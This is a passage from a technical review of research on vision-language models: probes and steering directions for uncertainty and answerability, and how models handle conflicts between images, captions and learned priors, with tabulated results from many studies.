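A related direction concerns evidence rather than tone. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave text-only models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. They computed mean differences between unanswerable and answerable cases at many layers and kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable". On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected using this direction fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for logistic regression. The best threshold differed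 between datasets. Adding the direction strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases.

Uncertainty directions may overlap with directions for answer correctness. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a direction that predicts whether a text model will answer correctly, and "I don't know" replies fall at its low end.

Two searches of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no test of Ji and colleagues' direction on images. A simple test would be to fit the direction on trivia questions, freeze it, and check whether it scores higher for blurred photographs than for sharp ones. Steering with the direction would then show whether it makes a VLM hedge about what is in an image.

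Comparisons of behaviour offer only indirect evidence. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, asked three VLMs and their text-only counterparts parallel questions, with and without images. The VLMs were less accurate but also less confident, so their stated confidence matched their accuracy better. But stated confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL was confidently wrong on 14% of questions when it gave its confidence along with its answer, and on 67% when it was asked to judge its answer afterwards.

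### The same answer with different confidence

A separate uncertainty signal can add information only if a model's confidence doesn't follow directly from its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, with full access to four VLMs. They made tiny changes to images that lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones, while leaving every character of the answer the same.

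They tested seven confidence measures, including the probability of the answer's tokens and probes of hidden states, on three sets of visual questions. They scored each measure by its AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones. For each model and question set, the median AUROC of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the original images and 0.09 or lower on the altered ones. On the altered images, the AUROC was below chance (0.5) in 83 of the 84 combinations of measure, model and question set.

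Suppose a correct answer starts with a confidence of 0.7 and a wrong one with 0.5. If the changes can lower the first to 0.3 and raise the second to 0.8, their order reverses. An AUROC near 0 therefore shows that the changes can move confidence by more than the usual gap between right and wrong answers. The measures still worked fairly well on ordinary photographs. Producing the near-zero scores also required knowing which answers were correct. For two of the measures, the researchers repeated the test using only the model's original confidence to decide whether to raise or lower each answer's confidence, and the median AUROCs were between 0.29 and 0.44.

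The paper's title is less surprising than it sounds, because "yes" can be well supported by one picture and a guess about another. The stronger finding is that confidence changes a lot even when the question is the same and the picture is nearly the same. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that 62% of the effect remained when they also kept the probabilities of all possible next tokens close to their original values. A confidence probe therefore measures something that the model's output does not determine. Probes trained to resist the changes lost the information that had made them useful.

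### Can a model tell that a picture lacks the answer?

In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) found almost no usable signal of answerability in InstructBLIP, an older VLM. They drew 10,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from UNK-VQA, a dataset that makes visual questions unanswerable by changing words or by replacing or masking parts of images. They tried the model's confidence, the similarity between image and question, an object detector's scores, and probes of the connector's output and the question's representation. All the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.54. A non-linear probe scored 0.77 on its training data but 0.51 on the test data, so it had mostly memorised examples.

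They also tested whether the model's reliance on the relevant part of the image predicts whether a question is answerable. They covered that part and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. The average drop was 0.143, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random area of the same size, so the model did rely on the relevant part. But the size of the drop separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.5004, which is about chance.

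Dependence on the picture differs from answerability because a model can use the picture to guess an answer it doesn't show. If the model is asked which shop sold the banana, it may guess a supermarket from the sticker. Covering the sticker then lowers its confidence, even though the photograph never showed which shop sold it.

The test that gave 0.5004 could have missed a weak signal, though not a strong one. Kim and colleagues could locate a region to cover for only 54.7% of the test questions, and they counted the rest as showing no change. If such regions were equally common for answerable and unanswerable questions, an AUROC of 0.58 among the covered cases would appear as only about 0.52 overall.

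A newer study found a much clearer signal, after dealing with a problem in the data. Some questions sound unanswerable whatever the picture shows, and some pictures give the label away whatever the question asks. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured this by training small non-linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states for the question alone or the image alone. Their accuracies at predicting answerability were:

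| Benchmark | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90% | 54% |
| TUBench | 69% | 61% |
| UNK-VQA | 54% | 53% |
| VAD-R | 48% | 48% |

The question-only probe also saw the answer options where a benchmark had them. Part of TUBench makes questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells, and the image-only probe detected these questions with over 99% accuracy. A high probe score on MM-UPD or TUBench is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the question with the image.

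VAD-R is He and Chen's own benchmark of 1,852 questions, half of them unanswerable, about unedited photographs. They built it by discarding questions whose answerability a question-only probe could predict. That probe used the same model as the later control, so the filtering partly guaranteed the control's 48%. Another text classifier might still find clues to answerability in the questions.

On VAD-R, they fitted two answerability directions to Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden states at the final prompt token, one while the model answered questions and the other while it judged whether each question was answerable. Like the mass-mean direction, each is a difference of means. They subtracted the mean for unanswerable questions from the mean for answerable ones, so a high score means that the question looks answerable.

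The judging direction had an AUROC of 0.92 on hidden states from runs in which the model judged answerability, and 0.90 on those from runs in which it only answered. So the signal is present even when the model isn't asked about answerability, and it lies along nearly the same direction. This is a kind of transfer between prompts, but both prompts included images, so it doesn't show that the direction also works for text.

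Several differences could explain why Kim and colleagues found so little. They used InstructBLIP, an older model, and did not probe the final prompt token in a late layer. UNK-VQA also includes questions that are unanswerable for different reasons. The image lacks the necessary information for only 23% of them, while others are hard to understand, have several plausible answers or need higher-level knowledge.

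### Why models answer anyway

A model can represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it. He and Chen measured how often models declined to answer VAD-R's unanswerable questions, first when they simply received the question and then when the prompt asked whether it was answerable:

| | Answering directly | Asked to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models: unanswerable questions rejected | 11.4% | 78.0% |
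| Eight open models: answerable questions accepted | 100% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models: unanswerable questions rejected | 16.3% | 94.9% |
| Three closed models: answerable questions accepted | 98.0% | 68.4% |

Part of the increase comes from the open models rejecting more questions of both kinds when asked to judge, including 23% of the answerable ones. The increase was much larger for unanswerable questions, so the models could tell the two kinds apart, but they mostly did not use this ability when answering.

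A model with a readable uncertainty signal will abstain only if some later part of it responds to the signal strongly enough to outweigh the tendency to give a fluent answer. He and Chen suggest that training weakens this response by mostly rewarding answers. LLaVA showed a similar gap between signal and answer when it said "yes" to questions about absent lamps, even though its visual tokens favoured the objects that were there.

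Pulling the hidden states for direct answers towards the scores from judging barely narrowed the gap. Training the model to write an "answerable" or "unanswerable" token before its reply worked much better. With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly answered or abstained on 86% of the 300 test questions, up from 57%. This shows that a model can learn to act on such information, but not that the original model would have used it under a different prompt.

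Models often fail to abstain even when given an explicit "unknown" option. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added this option to visual questions. Gemma 12B chose it for 78% of images with heavy noise but never when it received no image. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the same pattern, with 81% and 0%. These models seem to abstain in response to visible damage but not to a missing image.

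### A direction for refusing when evidence is insufficient

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) built a direction from a model's behaviour instead of the questions' labels. They gave three VLMs thousands of visually unanswerable questions and sorted the questions by whether the model refused or answered. The direction is the mean hidden state of the refused questions minus that of the answered ones, with the same mix of question types in both groups. Because all the questions are unanswerable, the direction can't simply represent whether a question is answerable.

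They added this direction while the models answered 900 new questions, and compared it with two controls of the same strength. A random direction tests whether any push of that size causes refusals. For the other control, they shuffled the "refused" and "answered" labels within each question type and computed the mean difference again. This tests whether the real labels matter. The changes for the controls, in percentage points, follow from the differences they published:

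| Model | Refusals without steering | Behaviour-based direction | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Only the behaviour-based direction increased refusals. It also did so under six other prompts, although the increase was small and uncertain in one of the 21 combinations of model and prompt. The controls are good, but Suresh and colleagues tried only one random and one shuffled direction per model. Telling the models to refuse when the image gave too little evidence had a larger effect, raising refusals by 19 to 45 points.

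The steered models didn't refuse any of 704 requests to describe an image, so the direction does not make them refuse every request. But these requests are clearly answerable. Answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones would be a harder test.

When steering turned answers into refusals, the stated reason was insufficient evidence in 43% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Most of the rest gave no clear reason, and few mentioned safety, which distinguishes this effect from the safety-refusal directions that other researchers have transferred from text to images. Suresh and colleagues caution against treating the direction as a universal representation of visual uncertainty.

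Steering individual features also gives uneven results. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They strengthened three of the abstention features and weakened three of the answering features. On the MM-UPD benchmark, this worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question, and less well when the options merely left out the right answer. They conclude that no single signal controls abstention. Some of the success may come from text alone, since detecting that the options don't fit the question doesn't require the image.

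Making a model less sure also doesn't make it say what is wrong. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) asked VLMs whether a chest X-ray supported a written report. They built a direction from mismatched and matched image-report pairs and added it to InternVL2-8B's hidden states. "Inconclusive" verdicts on mismatched pairs rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but the model never replied that the image contradicted the report. The evidence is thin. The published percentages fit a sample of 59 pairs, which would make the rise five verdicts. Probes for mismatch had AUROCs of only about 0.65, and Eldagla and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction.

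### Telling grounded confidence from guessing

A model may confidently say that a banana is yellow because it sees a yellow banana or because bananas usually are. An ordinary confidence probe is trained only on runs with the real image, so its training doesn't distinguish these two cases. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) adds that distinction with a method called blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR).

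They ran each training question twice, once with its image and once with a black image of the same size, and stored the hidden state at the final prompt token. A small non-linear probe learned to predict from the real-image state whether the model's answer was correct. For each correct answer, training also added a penalty if the probe was not sufficiently more confident with the real image than with the black one:

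penalty = max(0, γ − (p_real − p_blank))

Here p_real and p_blank are the probe's confidence in the two runs, and γ is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the model answers both of these questions correctly:

| Question | p_real | p_blank | Gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many bananas are on the table?" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "What colour is the banana?" (it is yellow) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

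The probe's confidence about the colour is nearly as high with a black image (0.75) as with the real one (0.80), so training lowers the first score or raises the second. If the model's hidden state when it guesses resembles its state with a black image, lowering the score for black images should also lower it for guesses. After training, the probe needs only the run with the real image.

The penalty does not guarantee this. A probe could satisfy it by learning to recognise black images, which would not help it detect guesses about real photographs. Training also uses no labels showing which answers were guesses. So the test is whether the penalty makes confidence more accurate on real images.

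BICR's extra terms modestly improved the probes' ability to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes were trained on 20,000 questions from one dataset of everyday scenes, then tested on that dataset and six others, including medical images and financial charts. Averaged over five VLMs, BICR's AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for a probe with the same design and tuning budget but without the extra terms. The extra terms also reduced the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy from 9.3 to 7.1 percentage points. Asking the models to rate their own answers gave an AUROC of 0.656.

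The improvement does not extend to every source of doubt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, collected photographs and questions from blind users and sorted them by what made them uncertain. They tested how well different measures separated each group from clear cases. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Measure | Poor image | Vague question | Image and question don't settle the answer |
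|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| BICR without the black-image penalty | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Disagreement in meaning among sampled answers | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the last column, the photographs and questions are clear, but the photograph lacks the evidence or the question could refer to several things. BICR was best at detecting poor images but close to chance here, while simple measures of the model's output still worked. Each group has only 122 to 150 examples, but this difference is too large to be noise. A probe that has learned to recognise weak visual input may not detect that a clear photograph lacks the evidence.

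Wang and colleagues found that some output measures may succeed partly by tracking the length of the answer. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve VLMs in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* and found that the best measure depended on answer length. The spread of token probabilities was nearly the best for short answers, the model's own judgment was best for single sentences, and disagreement in meaning was best at ranking longer answers. With errors limited to 20% of the answers given, the best single measure let models answer 46% of questions on average. A perfect measure would allow about 76%, given the models' average accuracy of 61%.

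## What happens when the image contradicts the accompanying text?

When an image and its text disagree, VLMs often encode the disagreement in their hidden states but still answer from the wrong source. Which source they use depends on the model, the pictures and where the text appears. A truth direction could therefore track what the image supports, what the text supports, or whichever of the two the model is about to follow.

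### Three kinds of conflict

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, distinguish three kinds of modality conflict:

- object conflict: the text mentions a cat, but the image shows only a dog
- attribute conflict: the text mentions a red apple, but the apple in the image is green
- relationship conflict: the text puts the cat on the table, but in the image it is on the floor

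The MMMC dataset contains 20,000 questions that contradict their images. GPT-4o-mini created them by changing a detail in ordinary questions about photographs. For example, the question "What color is the ball?" accompanies a picture of a surfing dog with no ball, and the correct reply is that there is no ball. In MMMC the correct answer always follows the image, but in other experiments it depends on whether the question is about the image or the text.

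### Pictures with the wrong caption

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with captions that named a randomly chosen wrong class, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked models either what was in the image or what the caption said, and offered five answers that always included both classes. They tested four 7-billion-parameter models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision) on five datasets.

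Nearly every model did worse on mismatched pairs than with the image or caption alone, and when models erred, they usually named the class from the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about captions than on questions about images, so they lean towards the image. Qwen2.5-VL's preference depended on the dataset. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, it named the image's class correctly 91.7% of the time and the caption's 86.0% of the time. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, those figures were 34.5% and 98.3%.

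A tiny picture may give a model too little evidence to outweigh a clear caption. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) proposes that a model's choice depends on how sure it would be from each source alone, plus a stable leaning towards one modality. Suppose the caption alone makes a model favour "cat" by 9 to 1, and the picture alone makes it favour "dog" by 3 to 2. If the sources are independent and the model has no initial preference between the two answers, Bayes' rule gives odds of 6 to 1 for "cat". If the model also leaned towards images by a factor of 10, the odds would be 5 to 3 for "dog".

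In the tests in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), the text alone favoured the intended answer in 92% to 96% of cases, and the image alone in 69% to 91%. Some of the models' apparent preference for text may therefore be due to weaker evidence from the image. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in counting. Models often corrected a prompt that overstated a small number of objects, but accepted the overstatement more often as the number of objects grew.

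### What the hidden states contain

To find out why the models failed, Hua and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from the mismatched pairs. One probe predicted the image's class and another the caption's. On Pascal VOC, both were very accurate after the early layers in all four models, whichever source the question asked about. The models therefore still represented both classes when they gave the wrong answer. Another probe, trained on matched and mismatched pairs, predicted whether the image and caption agreed. Its accuracy rose through the layers to nearly 1.0.

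Models differed in whether their hidden states mainly reflected the image's class or the caption's. Hua and colleagues clustered the states for mismatched pairs without using labels, setting the number of clusters to the number of classes. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the clusters matched the image classes and the caption classes separately. On Pascal VOC, the clusters from Qwen2.5-VL's last layer matched whichever source the question asked about, but on CIFAR-100 they matched the caption even when the question was about the image.

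Across all combinations of model, dataset and question, the gap between the two matches in the last layer had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. This strong correlation is not very surprising, because the last layer is one step from the output and its states should cluster by the answer the model is about to give. The clusters also provide evidence that the same question can reorganise a model's states for one set of pictures but not for another.

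### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues then looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that control this choice. They multiplied each head's output at the final token by numbers from −10 to 10 and recorded the answers. Router heads favour whichever source the question asks about. Promotion heads favour one source whatever the question. The table shows accuracy in percent after they multiplied one head of each kind by 10:

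| Head strengthened | Pascal VOC: asked about image | Pascal VOC: asked about caption | CIFAR-10: asked about image | CIFAR-10: asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image promotion | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption promotion | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

Hua and colleagues chose these heads because they improved performance on Pascal VOC, so the CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that the heads play the same role on other datasets. Strengthening the image promotion head also made the clusters match the image's classes more closely, while strengthening the caption promotion head did the opposite. But even with the router head at ten times its normal strength, the model got most CIFAR-10 images wrong. Strengthening the router head also lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for captions about the colours of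 birds.

Larger models have mostly overcome this problem when the question specifies whether to report the image or the caption. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, the same group tested 11 VLMs with mismatched captions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reported the requested source almost perfectly. When the researchers swapped the markers that label the image and the caption, models could still report what the image showed, but their accuracy on the caption fell to about chance. Image tokens differ so much from text tokens that a model can recognise them without a label, while a caption looks like any other text in the prompt.

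### Is the agreement probe a truth probe?

The agreement probe is close to a probe for grounded truth. If we treat "A photo of a cat" as a claim and the picture as the evidence, the two agree exactly when the claim is true of the picture. If each class is about as common in matched pairs as in mismatched ones, a linear probe can score near 1.0 only if the model has already compared the image with the text.

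Hua and colleagues also tested the probe on classes it had not seen in training. It did about as well on these as on familiar classes in the middle layers, and slightly worse in the last layers. In the early layers, it failed on pairs that combined a familiar class with a new one. Its accuracy on these pairs, all of which were mismatched, started at 0%, so in those layers it must have been detecting something other than agreement.

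Even in later layers, the probe may be detecting whether the caption and image match rather than whether the caption is true. "This is not a photo of a cat" is true of a picture of a dog, even though the caption mentions a different animal. A probe for matching subjects would classify this pair as a mismatch, while a probe for grounded truth would classify the caption as true. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because all the captions for everyday objects were affirmative. The probe might also be detecting the model's lower certainty on mismatched pairs.

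Hua and colleagues also did not compare the agreement probe with a truth direction from text. A matched design could do this by pairing the same captions with written descriptions and with pictures. Negated captions would show whether the text probe tracks truth or only the match between words and objects.

A single direction may not cover every kind of conflict. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained probes on three reasoning VLMs to detect conflicts between image and text, between image and learned knowledge, and between text and learned knowledge. The AUROCs ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, and the probes rarely confused text–knowledge conflicts with the others. However, each example contained only one kind of conflict, and the tasks differed considerably, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the task. One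 model wrote an average of 1,769 tokens on the image–text conflicts and 239 on the text–knowledge conflicts.

### Heads that drive or resist a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, searched for the attention heads that make a model accept a false premise. They used five VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the object conflicts in MMMC, where each misleading question has a counterpart without the false premise. Their method, path patching, has three steps:

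1. The model receives an image and the misleading question.
2. It receives the same image with the neutral question.
3. The researchers repeat the first run, but replace one head's output with its output from the neutral run.

They measured how far this reduced the model's lean towards the false answer:

importance = L(misleading) − L(patched), where L = log p(false answer) − log p(correct answer)

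If L is 2.0 in the misleading run and 1.5 after patching, the head's importance is +0.5, so it was promoting the hallucination. If L rises to 2.3, the importance is −0.3, so the head was suppressing it.

Averaged over the five models, the total driving effect was 1.51 times the total resisting effect. Jiang and colleagues see this imbalance as one reason why the models accept the false premise. Some imbalance follows from the method, though. The misleading question pushes the model towards the false answer, so restoring heads to their neutral state should, on balance, push it back. The concentration of resistance in fewer heads is more informative. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of all resisting effects, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14.0% of all driving effects.

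They then set the outputs of the main driving heads to zero while the models generated answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the false premise, before and after:

| Model | Object | Attribute | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 |
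| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 |

Removing the same number of random heads changed little, and removing the resisting heads made hallucinations more common. Jiang and colleagues found the driving heads using only object conflicts, but these heads also mattered for the other two kinds of conflict. They therefore seem to support a general tendency to accept the question's premise.

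The resisting heads also carry a signal of conflict. A linear probe of their average output distinguished misleading object questions from neutral ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Jiang and colleagues don't report how well a probe would perform using only the question's wording, so some of this performance may come from the text. They switched off the driving heads only when the probe detected a conflict. This reduced hallucinations in all five models, but accuracy on neutral questions fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3, 6.5 in LLaVA, and less than two in the other three.

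### When the false text is in the model's own reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can also mislead itself, if an early mistake becomes part of the text it reads later. Lyu and colleagues simulated this with the false statements that they inserted into models' reasoning. On average, models recovered more often when the evidence was text, but the gap varied widely between models and sometimes reversed. The table shows recovery rates in percent, with a data table as the text version of each chart and the original wording as that of each maths image:

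| Model | Photo | Description | Chart | Data table | Maths image | Maths text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 85 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59 | 52 | 79 | 70 | 83 | 88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 | 95 | 57 | 96 | 85 | 93 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20 | 88 | 42 | 35 | 63 | 67 |
| Average of ten models | 50 | 86 | 69 | 79 | 78 | 87 |

The gap between text and image for photographs is partly due to how Lyu and colleagues wrote the descriptions. In a subset of 500 questions, they added a clause to 110 descriptions because the original text left out the relevant detail. The gap was 49 percentage points for these questions and 31 for the rest. So the descriptions sometimes made the fact unusually easy to find, but a large gap remains without the added clauses.

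Neither uncertainty about the picture nor inattention to it explains the failures. On photo questions where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99, it still recovered from the false statement only 47.5% of the time. In the four models that Lyu and colleagues examined, runs that ended in the false answer had at least 74% as much attention on the image as runs that recovered. Doubling the attention to image tokens in two models barely helped.

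Models differed in whether they recovered more often from a false statement in their own reasoning or in the user's prompt. When Lyu and colleagues moved the statement from the reasoning to the prompt, Kimi-VL's recovery rate on photographs rose from 17% to 64%, but Gemma-4's fell from 84% to 37%. Opening the statement with "Looking at the image" usually made recovery less likely, perhaps because the text implied that the model had already checked the image.

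Models can learn to check statements against an image. Lyu and colleagues trained InternVL3.5-8B on examples of reasoning that began with a false statement and corrected it from the image. Its recovery rate across all three kinds of question rose from 61% to 88%, compared with 70% after training on the same questions with true statements. The improvement carried over to the "Looking at the image" phrasing, which was not in the training data. Adding a promise to check the image worked less well, and made some models reject true statements on charts and maths problems.

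Lyu and colleagues also came close to testing a probe for grounded truth. They trained linear probes to tell true statements about photographs from false ones, using the hidden state at the end of the inserted statement. In the better of two layers, accuracy was 82% for InternVL3.5-8B and 83% for MiMo-VL-7B. But the false statements often used the word "blue", so the probes may have relied partly on wording. Lyu and colleagues give no wording-only baseline for this test.

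In a harder test, a probe had to predict the correct attribute from the hidden state after a false statement. A baseline classifier given only the false attribute was right 28.8% of the time. The probe for InternVL3.5-8B did about as well in the later of the two layers, at 33.3%, and the one for MiMo-VL-7B reached 41.5%. These hidden states therefore contain at most weak information about the correct attribute.

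### Misleading text in commercial models

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested six larger models on 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question about each picture and a false sentence supporting the answer common sense would suggest.

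Lai and Huang compared giving the model everything at once with a two-step procedure. In the two-step version, the model first described the picture without seeing the false sentence. A second call then received the description and the sentence, with instructions to trust a confident description over conflicting text. In a control, the model also saw the sentence during the first step. The accuracies, in percent, were:

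| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Two steps, text in both | Two steps, text only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

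These models scored low with the image alone, so they often gave the ordinary answer even without misleading text. Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false text. The other five did better, probably because the prompt with text also told them to prioritize the image. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false text makes most of these models do worse.

GPT-5.1 provides the clearest evidence that text can change how a model reads a picture. In a two-step procedure, its accuracy was 20.5 points higher when the first step left out the false sentence than when it included it. This result depends on how persuasive the text is. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with the image and text together. The text was always wrong in these tests, so a rule that favours the image could only help. The same rule would do harm when the model misreads a picture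 that the text describes correctly.

### Whose truth would a truth direction report?

Suppose a photograph of a blue banana carries the caption "A ripe yellow banana", and a truth probe scores the claim "The banana is yellow". The result depends on what the probe tracks:

| What the probe tracks | Score for "The banana is yellow" |
|---|---|
| What the image supports | Low |
| What the caption supports | High |
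| The source that the question asks about | Low for a question about the image, high for one about the caption |
| The source that the model is about to follow | High if the model follows the caption |
| Whether the image and caption agree | Low, and equally low for "The banana is blue" |

Whether a high score is a mistake depends on the aim. Bao and colleagues note that following a false passage is acceptable if the aim is to be faithful to the context, but not if it is to be factually correct. Researchers must decide which they want before they label the data.

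We can describe the first two possibilities, and any mixture of them, with a simple sum:

score = b + w(image) · s(image) + w(text) · s(text)

Here b is a constant, each s is +1 if that source supports the claim and −1 if it contradicts it, and each w is the weight the probe gives that source. If b is 0 and the weights are 0.5 for the image and 1.5 for the text, the yellow claim scores +1, which agrees with the caption. If the weights are swapped, it scores −1. But when the image and caption agree, both probes give the same score, either +2 or −2, so they can't be distinguished using ordinary captioned photographs. This is the visual counterpart of the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu found in text.

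Text-only results suggest that the caption would have some influence even when the model has reason to reject it. In Schouten and colleagues' experiments, descriptions labelled as incorrect still had some influence. A contradictory caption might also rotate the truth direction, as contradictory passages did in Adarsh and colleagues' experiments.

A probe on later layers may mostly track the source that the model is about to follow. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten omni-modal models a sentence, a picture and a sound that each pointed to a different answer. Eight models chose the picture's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence's answer in 7%. Linear probes could predict a model's choice from its middle to late layers, but not from its early ones.

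The same probes also detected hallucinations on POPE without being trained on it, with an average AUROC of 0.94 across three models. They estimated how strongly the model favoured the misleading modality, so a probe can detect false answers about images without measuring whether any claim is true. Equally good performance on POPE would therefore not be enough to show that a text truth direction tracks truth.

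A truth direction learned from text would probably agree with the image in some models and the caption in others, and would often match the model's answer in late layers. A probe based on it would be least useful when the model follows the wrong source, because it would score the false answer as true. The middle layers are more promising because both sources' answers are still readable there. Knowledge learned in training would also affect the probe's score, and Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that models rely on this knowledge more when an image, rather than text, identifies the subject.

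## What happens when the image contradicts what the model has learned?

When a picture contradicts what a vision-language model has learned, the model usually reports an unusual colour correctly but often gives the usual number of legs even when the picture shows a different number. Its hidden states can contain information about the right answer even when it gives the wrong one. Several groups of researchers conclude that these models perceive images well but fail to use what they perceive when answering. That seems right for some errors, but in others the model may never have made out the relevant detail.

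### When the picture's colour overtakes the remembered one

If a model calls a blue banana yellow, its answer matches world truth but not grounded truth. The model may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it but answered from its language prior. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in ten VLMs, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It used the counterfactual images from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), with 493 items about colour and 727 in which two objects' usual sizes are reversed.

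At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and compared the scores for the picture's answer ("blue") and the remembered one ("yellow"). The crossover is the first layer at which "blue" overtakes "yellow" and is still ahead one layer later. The table gives its average depth for six of the models, and how often the picture's colour was ahead at the final layer:

| Model | Crossover, as a share of depth | Picture's colour ahead at the end |
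|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% |

An early crossover doesn't guarantee a right answer, since LLaVA-OneVision crosses over almost as late as InternVL2-8B but follows the picture far more often. The size results are less reliable. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, the results matched the original ones only about half the time, which suggests the models were reacting to keywords.

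Some of the colour "failures" may not be wrong answers. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the picture's colour ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next words, so these models were probably about to begin with another word, such as "The". The higher-ranked of "blue" and "yellow" at that point may not be the colour the model eventually names. In a later experiment on 293 of the same items, InternVL2-8B was 83.6% accurate, compared with 58% in the table.

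### Is the colour still there when the answer is wrong?

To measure how strongly a model registers the unusual colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared its hidden states for the recoloured picture and the original:

distance = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖

They measured this distance three-quarters of the way to the crossover. On average, it was between 0.81 and 1.20 times as large when the model followed the picture as when it followed its prior. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models, and in three of the other four the distance was larger when the model followed its prior.

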